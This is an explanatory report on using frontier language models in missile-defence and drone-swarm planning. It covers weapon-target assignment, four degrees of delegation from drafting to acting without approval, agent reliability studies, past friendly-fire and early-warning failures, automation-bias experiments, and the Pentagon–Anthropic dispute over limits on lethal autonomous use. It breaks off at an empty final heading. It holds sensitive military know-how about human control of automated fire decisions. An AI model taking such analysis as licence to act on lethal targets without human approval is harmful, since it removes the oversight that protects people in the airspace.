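# Frontier AI models in missile-defence and drone-swarm planning: reliability, escalation and human control

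## Where a language model could enter missile defence and drone swarms

Missile defence means finding a missile or drone in flight and destroying it before it arrives, usually with another missile, called an interceptor. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another, rather than each having its own operator. Both depend on command and control, meaning the people, rules and software that turn sensor data into orders. Computers have done much of that work for decades, but the proposal to give some of it to large language models (LLMs) is new. LLMs are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text, answer instructions in ordinary language and can write plans, code or commands. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

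Several governments are exploring military uses of language models, the United States most visibly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on the legal and moral risks of using them in military decisions, lists several American systems. One is Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for adversary analysis and planning. Another is Thunderforge, a pilot by Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft for wargames and for planning across a theatre of war.

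Most software used in missile defence is not a language model, and calling all of it AI causes much confusion. Fixed rules are instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as raising an alarm when an object has a certain speed and heading. Optimisation software searches a huge number of possible allocations for one that scores well on a formula. A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to sort images or radar signals into categories such as bird, drone, warhead or debris. A language model produces text, which may be an order. A good record for one kind of software is weak evidence that another kind is reliable.

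### The steps of a missile defence

The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for the American system, divides the interception of a ballistic missile into ten steps, which can be condensed to seven: detect the missile, track it, tell the warhead from decoys, assign an interceptor, authorise the launch, fire, and check the result. There is little time for any of them. By the agency's figures, there are one to five minutes to hit a missile while its engine is burning. The missile can then coast through space for twenty minutes. Its final descent is very short, and the agency considers this the least desirable phase for an interception.

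Detection starts with satellites that pick up the heat of a missile's exhaust. American satellites have done this since 1970, according to *Sensors and Command and Control*, a chapter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fixed rules usually trigger an alert when a hot spot is bright enough and moves like a rocket, and the alert directs the radars to it. The radars then track the object. Software repeatedly predicts where it will be at the next pulse, compares the prediction with the echo and corrects it. This tracking uses fixed physical and statistical calculations, and a language model has nothing to add to them.

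Finding the warhead is much harder. After burnout it flies on among launch debris and perhaps decoys, in what CSIS's *How It Works* calls a threat cloud. Low-frequency radars can follow the cloud over great distances but can't distinguish the objects inside it well. Higher-frequency X-band radars produce sharp pictures but have a narrow view. The big sea-based one covers an arc of only 25 degrees and relies on other sensors to direct it. Trained signal classifiers are well suited to this task, alongside fixed rules and stored records of how known missiles looked in earlier launches.

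The Pentagon is also seeking AI for this step. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that could separate closely spaced objects and keep a running picture of missile and space threats, as Peck reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The unit wants results on the screen within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The inputs include video, radar and written intelligence reports. A language model could plausibly process the reports, but the radar returns are a task for a classifier.

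Next comes weapon-target assignment, the problem of deciding which interceptor should engage which threat. Take an invented case. Twenty drones are flying at a base that has twenty-four interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of hitting the drone it goes after. One interceptor per drone leaves four spare. A drone with one interceptor on it gets through 30 per cent of the time, a drone with two only 9 per cent. If all twenty-four have to go in a single volley, the base should expect about five drones to get through at best (16 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 5.16), and the decision that remains is which four drones get the second shot. An attack of this sort, with so many weapons at once that it threatens to overwhelm the defence, is a saturation attack. Engineers write the general problem like this:

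$$\min \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here V is the damage drone j would do if it got through, p is the chance that interceptor i hits it, and x is 1 if interceptor i targets drone j and 0 otherwise. Each interceptor can target at most one drone.

If the interceptors differ in distance or speed, there are 20^24 ways to assign them to targets, which is more than 10^31, so optimisation software has long been used for this task. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) applies a standard technique for large sets of yes-or-no choices, and it cites earlier work with methods ranging from simple greedy rules to genetic algorithms.

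A language model could in principle choose the pairings itself. More modestly, it could turn an officer's instruction ("protect the fuel first, keep four back") into the values and limits that the optimiser needs. The model could still get those numbers wrong, but a person can check them.

According to the Missile Defense Agency, the launch command goes out if a human operator determines that the incoming missile is a credible threat. Some air defences can operate with less human involvement. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts the countries that have "automatic" or "semi-automatic" air defence. Its examples include the Phalanx, a gun for last-moment defence at short range, and the Patriot missile system. Neither relies on a language model for its automatic modes. Software that recognises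 targets dates from the 1970s, and the use of machine learning in weapons was still experimental in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017).

Firing also relies on calculation. Fire-control computers work out when to launch and send corrections during the flight, and the interceptor steers itself over the last stretch. Other sensors then check whether the threat is gone, using rules and classifiers. If it is not, fire control should already have another shot planned. If the base in the example can fire twenty interceptors, check the results, and then send the last four after the surviving drones, it should expect a little over three drones to get through instead of the five expected without the check. Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States is planning, has to carry out these same steps.

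### The steps of a swarm mission

A swarm mission has a looser sequence. Someone states the aim, software divides the tasks, the drones move, the group adapts when it loses members, and someone or something decides whether to use force. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, uses the term more broadly, describing swarming as the deployment of multiple weapon systems together. That would include twenty drones that each fly a stored route and never exchange a signal, which the stricter definition excludes.

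A language model fits most naturally into stating the aim, because commanders already do this in words. Software that turns such an instruction into tasks for many uncrewed vehicles is called an orchestrator, and the Pentagon has offered prize money for one that takes instructions in plain language. Dividing the tasks is the same assignment problem, with search areas or targets in place of incoming drones, and is usually done with optimisation software.

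Drones move by fixed rules, such as keeping a set distance from their neighbours, holding a given height and steering round a mast. A drone has to correct its flight many times a second, so a large model that takes seconds to answer is unsuitable for that control loop. When drones drop out, the usual remedy is to rerun the allocation for those that remain. A language model might help if the losses change the aim itself, for example because too few drones are left to watch both roads. An image classifier can suggest what the camera is looking at, but whether to attack it is a question of authority that better recognition does not settle.

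### Four degrees of delegation

How much an armed force hands over to a model is separate from which step the model works on. In the table, a course of action is a military plan offered to a commander as one of several options.

| Degree | What the model does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts | Writes scenarios for training or study | Edits them, uses them or throws them away |
| 2. Recommends | Offers one or more courses of action | Chooses; nothing happens until then |
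| 3. Tasks, with a veto | Sends orders to launchers or drones | Watches, and can stop an order |
| 4. Acts without approval | Sends orders that take effect at once | Sets limits beforehand, reviews afterwards |

The second degree puts a human in the loop, so the system cannot act until a person approves the action. The third puts a human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The fourth leaves the human out of the loop. The Pentagon's definitions differ slightly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses "in the loop" for weapons that engage only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Under that definition, one click on "the northern group" might cover all twenty drones.

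People often confuse these terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although people assume it does. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a much more flexible standard.

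Suppose the base's sensors detect the twenty drones fifteen kilometres away, approaching at 150 kilometres an hour. The crew has six minutes before they arrive. The drones came from a country that is not yet in the war, and a light aircraft is crossing the same stretch of sky.

At the first degree, the model wrote the raid as a training exercise months ago, and an instructor removed a drone that flew impossibly fast. The US Army has sponsored research on this kind of use, including *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025). A mistake the instructor misses does some harm because crews rehearse the wrong thing, but there is time to find it.

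At the second degree, the model reads the live list of tracks and writes three options. The base can spread its interceptors to protect the fuel depot. It can accept damage to the runway and hold eight interceptors back for a second wave. Or it can defend itself and strike the launch site across the border. The attraction is speed. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier system, COA-GPT, that turns a commander's text or images into courses of action within seconds.

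The strike across the border is an escalation, a step that makes a conflict more intense, wider or more likely to turn nuclear. The model has presented the strike to an officer with five minutes left, in the same even tone as the other two options, but has not carried it out.

That officer is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant about military uses and found that it mixed useless answers with useful ones so confidently that they were hard to tell apart. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. That may not help the officer, who has reason to check less carefully after a long run of sound recommendations.

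At the third degree, the model sends twenty-four assignments to the launchers, and each goes ahead unless the officer objects. If examining one assignment properly takes fifteen seconds, examining all twenty-four takes six minutes, which is all the time available. The officer can stop any launch but can examine only a few assignments before the launches happen. If the model has assigned an interceptor to the light aircraft, the officer's chance of stopping it in time depends largely on where that assignment is in the list.

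At the fourth degree, no one checks the target before launch. The officer influences the decision only through limits set beforehand, such as firing only within a given airspace, never at anything sending a civil transponder signal, and never across the border. These limits should be fixed rules outside the model, so that its output cannot override them. They would not protect the light aircraft if its transponder were off.

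### Reliability, and why a good answer is not yet a plan

A model has to be more reliable the further down that table it works. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering and divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether the model behaves the same way when a task is repeated. Robustness is whether it continues to work when a tool fails or the request is reworded. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how severe its failures are.

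Run-to-run agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that sends the spare interceptor after the wrong drone every time has perfect agreement. A model that is right nine times in ten, with its errors falling at random, gets all five repeats of a task right only 59 per cent of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore separates the average success rate from the share of tasks on which every run succeeds.

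The distinction has persisted as models have improved. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, switching off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Outcomes still varied from run to run, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy. The tasks were web research and airline customer service, so the numbers do not carry over to air defence, but the practical advice does. A system that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. In the table's terms, it might be acceptable at the second degree but not at the fourth.

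Even a consistent answer may not be a workable plan. In computing, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal, with each action possible when its turn comes. Fluent text can look like a plan but fail because one step fires an interceptor that an earlier step already used, or launches from a battery that is still reloading. Classical planning programs produce only valid sequences. Language models don't guarantee this, even though Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the best of them now match conventional planners on results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of their 360 test problems, against 234 for the strongest conventional planner. The count of 245 depended on a separate program that checked every plan and rejected those that broke the rules.

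A base could copy that arrangement by having the model write the plan and a small fixed program check that every interceptor exists, is in range and appears only once, and that no order breaks a standing limit. This check takes a fraction of a second. It doesn't verify the facts behind the plan, so if the list of tracks wrongly shows the light aircraft as a twenty-first drone, an order to shoot it down will pass.

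## Past errors in automated air defence and missile warning

Air defence crews can fire at something they should have left alone, or fail to stop an attack. Both errors have killed people since 2003, sometimes when a person at the controls could have acted differently. None of the systems involved was a language model, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a language model would be wrong. The cases are more useful for what they show about the crews, because an officer supervising a language model would be in much the same position.

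### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery combines a radar, a computer and missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, it had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Nine ballistic missiles threatened areas under Patriot protection, and the crews engaged all nine. Eight engagements succeeded, and the board judged that the ninth probably did too. Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

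A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, ZG710, as it returned to its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, reports that the pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

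The computer had applied its rules correctly. It identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

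The missing reply had several causes. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

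This crew was in the loop in the strict sense, since the missile would not have launched without their action. They could have refused to fire, but they had little evidence to justify refusing. The lack of a reply to the IFF query seemed to confirm the symbol, but a missing reply was already one of the criteria for displaying it, so the crew in effect counted the same evidence twice. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed reckless.

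The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. US Central Command traced the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and it found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors. The others included the classification criteria, the training, the battery's isolation and a return route that took no account of where the Patriots were. The British account is more useful to designers of such systems, because transponders will inevitably fail sometimes.

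The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names its pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who died after a Patriot battery classified his jet as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents and identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Air defence systems did not share their data well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties.

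With so many more friendly sorties than missiles, even a low error rate can make many of the alarms false. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of the missile symbols would be friendly aircraft. At one mistake in 1,000 sorties, the software would be 99.9 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft, but more than four missile symbols in five would be false. A crew that had learned to trust the software from simulated missile raids would have no way of sensing how often its alarms were wrong.

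The board's remedy was more operator control over the battery's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it.

### Friendly fire since 2024

More control did not prevent a similar error two decades later. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed a jet whose crew ejected just in time. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation found the ship had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group then attacking the ships. The strike group had already shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18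 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

Many of the investigation's findings resemble those of the Tornado inquiry. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown" rather than "friendly".

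Navy officials told The War Zone that they had found the IFF fault "across the board", well beyond one ship. They said they had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the automated combat system on these warships.

The investigators still judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given the information he had, and the Navy relieved him of command. They also blamed weak teamwork. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy referred to a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody pressed the captain hard enough to reconsider.

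The timing shows that the power to stop an engagement may be of little use. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. Marine Corps Times reports that a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Even an order after two minutes would have come too late for the first jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

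In 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States lost three more jets to an ally. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait to Kuwaiti air defences, and all six crew members survived. By September the Congressional Research Service also listed the jets as lost to friendly fire, according to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. This may not be another Patriot case, however. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Three Iranian pilots have since claimed on state television that their own intrusion into Kuwait caused the confusion, though they have an obvious interest in saying so, as Binnie (2026) reports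 in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the case is evidence about human error in a crowded sky and only very weak evidence about automation.

An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The Yeshiva World's *FRIENDLY FIRE* (2026) relays a report that another American fighter apparently hit it, but Central Command was still investigating the cause, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 281*.

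### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a warning system occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the new early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

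Petrov later said he doubted the alarm because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and because he did not trust such a new system. He was also far from certain. His first reason did not depend on the warning system, and the Patriot crew had no such independent reason to doubt theirs. They might have reasoned similarly that a lone object in airspace full of returning coalition jets was more likely to be a jet, but nobody had trained them to.

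Petrov's situation was easier in two other respects. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so he had minutes to think, while the Patriot crew had only one. His job was also to report, not to launch. His story does not show that a human check makes a warning system safe. Another officer might have passed the alarm on, and if the missiles had been real, Petrov's doubt would have left his government even less time to respond.

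### Attacks and intrusions that nobody stopped

On the morning of 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border that housed about 350 troops. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70. According to the Army's investigation, as reported by Stars and Stripes (2025), intelligence warned about ninety minutes before the strike that militias were discussing an attack, and the second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant. At 5:30 the team was watching an American drone return to land. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew and their surveillance camera were still following the American drone. The attacking drone exploded at 5:35.

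Early explanations differed. In The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*, two officials said the defenders had mistaken the attacking drone for the returning one. Later, officials quoted in an article that UAS Vision republished said the attacking drone had flown too low for radar to detect. The full investigation instead found that the radar had picked up an object and the crew had failed to assess it. Crew members recalled only two objects that they had taken for birds or thought too distant to matter. Their radars could not classify an object as a drone, and they were exhausted from twelve-hour night shifts. With an enlisted leader in charge rather than an officer, they also did not feel empowered to make big decisions.

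The Tower 22 outpost had no interceptors when a drone struck it, only electronic systems that jam or divert drones. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had turned down its request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) presents the attack as a failure to tell friend from enemy and notes that no interceptor was fired. Better identification could not have led to an interception, but it could have led to an alarm, and four minutes' warning is long enough for many people to reach a bunker.

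An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. The Army found that no radar had detected it, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Even an alert crew would therefore have had nothing to assess. The soldiers had been in bunkers since seven in the morning. Loudspeakers announced "all clear" at about 9:38, and the drone struck some twenty minutes later. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect the soldiers, but officers who served there dispute this. They told the Associated Press that two generals had gone ahead with the site despite knowing that it lacked defences against drones, as The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* reports.

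In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome and want the government to buy better decision software for it. The base detected the drones but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. It isn't clear that holding fire was an error. If the operators were hobbyists, shooting would have dropped debris on a populated area with no benefit, but if they were spies, holding fire let them observe the base for 17 nights. Either way, a more accurate classifier or a faster planner would not have given anyone the authority to act.

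### Why reducing one error can increase the other

A crew almost never knows for certain what a track is. Let *p* be the probability that it is hostile, *M* the harm if a hostile object gets through, and *F* the harm of destroying a friendly one. Leaving aside the cost of the interceptor and the chance that it misses, firing does less expected harm than holding fire when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

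If losing the base and shooting down a friendly jet would be equally bad, the crew should fire when the track is more likely hostile than not. If losing the base would be ten times as bad, they should fire at any track with more than a 9 per cent chance of being hostile. They will then sometimes shoot down friendly jets even if they make no mistakes.

Here is an invented month at one base, with 20 hostile drones and 1,000 friendly flights.

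| Rule | Hostile drones that get through | Friendly aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at the first match | 1 | 10 |
| Wait for a second look | 6 | 1 |
| Fire at the first match, with reliable transponders | 1 | 1 |

Waiting spares nine friendly aircraft but lets five more drones through. A second look would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the delay could have killed the Patriot crew. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control because automatic operation had led to wrongful firing. At Tower 22, the operators already controlled every step, and they were looking at the wrong drone. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, intends to shift towards automation as a threat accelerates, which accepts a higher risk of wrongful firing to reduce the risk of responding too late.

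Events in Kuwait may illustrate the trade-off. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* notes that the F-15Es went down less than a day after the drone hit Port Shuaiba, when Kuwaiti forces were on edge. People who have just seen a drone get through have good reason to fire sooner. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the drone strike led to the shootdown.

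Only the change in the last row of the table improves one result without worsening another, and it does so by providing better information rather than changing the rule. The RAF board stated that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement of the Tornado. Working transponders and data links would have done more to protect that crew than a more capable AI planner.

Another option is to automate the responses that do little harm when they are wrong. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that in Israel a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds with no human in the chain, under rules written in advance and rehearsed against thousands of real launches. A false alarm disturbs people's sleep, whereas a false launch can kill a crew. An automatic alarm at Tower 22 might have woken people for a flock of birds on other nights, and after enough false alarms they might have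 stayed in bed, but that is still a much better trade-off than the one the crew faced.

### Experiments on automation bias

In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reproduced both kinds of error among students doing a simulated flying task. Some students had only gauges, which were always right. Others also had a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with gauges alone. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65 per cent followed the recommendation even though the gauges contradicted it. Missing an event that the aid did not point out resembles the error at Tower 22, where nothing prompted the crew to look, and following a wrong recommendation resembles the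 error in the Tornado case.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to air defence in a 2024 study. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore lead officers to rely too much on AI.

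Both experiments used civilians, so the figures may not hold for a trained crew. Training can make operators more or less likely to trust an automated system, and it made the Patriot crews more likely to.

### What carries over to a language model

The Patriot crew arguably exercised the human judgment that American policy requires and still shot down the Tornado. The double counting in that case would be easy to repeat with a model. An officer who checks a model's recommendation against the same list of tracks the model used learns almost nothing new. The officer needs a source the model has not used, such as a camera, a flight plan or a call to the neighbouring unit, and enough time to consult it.

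Hidden faults in the inputs would also be a problem for AI models. The sailors on Gettysburg did not know that their IFF had failed, and a model given the same track tagged "unknown" would also lack that information unless the system reported its own faults. A model might flag the tag as suspect because three hours of Link 16 data were missing, whereas a fixed rule would do so only if a programmer had anticipated the case. But the model might equally produce a persuasive argument that the track was a cruise missile.

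If a language model made a similar error, the cause would be harder to find. The RAF board was able to compare the Tornado's descent with the criteria in the Patriot computer, see why it matched and recommend narrower criteria. A language model has no such list. Investigators could ask it why it classified a jet as a missile, but it would generate the explanation after the fact, and that explanation might not describe what caused the error.

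## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over missile and swarm scenarios

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, began arguing over who decides what the armed forces may use the model for. Much of the argument concerned hypothetical attacks by missiles and drone swarms, and it ended with the Pentagon banning the company from its supply chain. These scenarios do not show how well Claude would perform in a real attack, but they led both sides to state what they would let a language model do without a person's approval.

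### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The fullest public account of the talks is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Both prohibitions were in force in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

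Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of its AI work that August. He told the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of terms, including a ban on using Claude to plan strikes with bombs or missiles. In the autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

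### Two scenarios and a disputed answer

Michael says he tested Anthropic's terms with two scenarios. In one, hypersonic missiles (faster than five times the speed of sound) approach and American forces have 90 seconds to respond. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes the version he told on a podcast, in which the missile was Chinese and the defence was Golden Dome. He argued that a human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye, and that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. In the other scenario, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers, and a defence system uses AI to shoot them down with a laser.

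Michael himself said that Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for both the missiles and the drone swarm, and that it readily granted the one for the swarm. He told Pirate Wires that, for the missiles, the company said there might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens".

Albergotti (2026) made public an exchange between the Pentagon and Anthropic about missile attacks, in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the Pentagon should check with the company in the middle of a missile attack. A company spokesman called that "patently false" and said that every version of the contract Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defence "and similar uses".

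Reports differ on the date and the type of missile. Albergotti dates the exchange to early December and describes hypersonic missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* refers to the same meeting but puts it in January and describes a nuclear attack with an intercontinental ballistic missile. The best evidence for the date is Michael's declaration to the court, which places the meeting on 4 December 2025. As Judge Lin quotes it, the declaration attributes the remark to "Anthropic leadership" without naming Amodei, and it doesn't mention a missile. It describes a call "in real time" to authorise an exception to one of the company's limits.

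The disagreement over the missile may be partly one of wording, since intercontinental missiles also fly at more than five times the speed of sound, the usual threshold for "hypersonic". The type of missile still affects how bad the alleged answer sounds, because phoning a software company would be foolish but possible during an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight, and absurd with 90 seconds left.

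Both accounts could be partly true. Amodei may have offered a general exemption for missile defence and then suggested a call when Michael pressed him on cases outside it. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his version. In the memo that justified the ban, he described the alleged requirement as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

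### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent because they treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

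Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

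### Whether forces can plan by exception

Michael objects to exceptions mainly because nobody can list them all in advance. He said he could not foresee every case for a department of three million people, or every use of AI over the next 20 years. An unnamed Pentagon official made the same point to Albergotti, saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

Michael's own scenarios only weakly support this objection, because both are easy to foresee. Officers already decide in advance when a weapon such as the Phalanx gun may fire automatically. A single clause exempting defence against incoming missiles and drones would have covered both scenarios, so no phone call would have been needed.

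The objection is stronger where it is unclear whether such a clause applies. For example, the base might defend itself with drones that ram the attacking drones and then follow the last few back to the truck that launched them. Ramming the drones is clearly defence, but bombing the truck's crew may not be, even though one program planned the whole operation. The truck might escape while the commander waits for a lawyer to decide whether the exemption covers the strike.

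Anthropic's restriction would not necessarily stop that commander, though. It applied to autonomous warfare, so an officer who looked at the truck and approved the strike would probably comply without contacting the company. Exceptions are needed only where there is no time for a person to approve each attack, so far fewer would be needed than Michael suggests. Much would still depend on whether the contract defined "autonomous" to include strikes made under a single approval for everything the drones might find that night.

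### Whether a supplier could withdraw in a crisis

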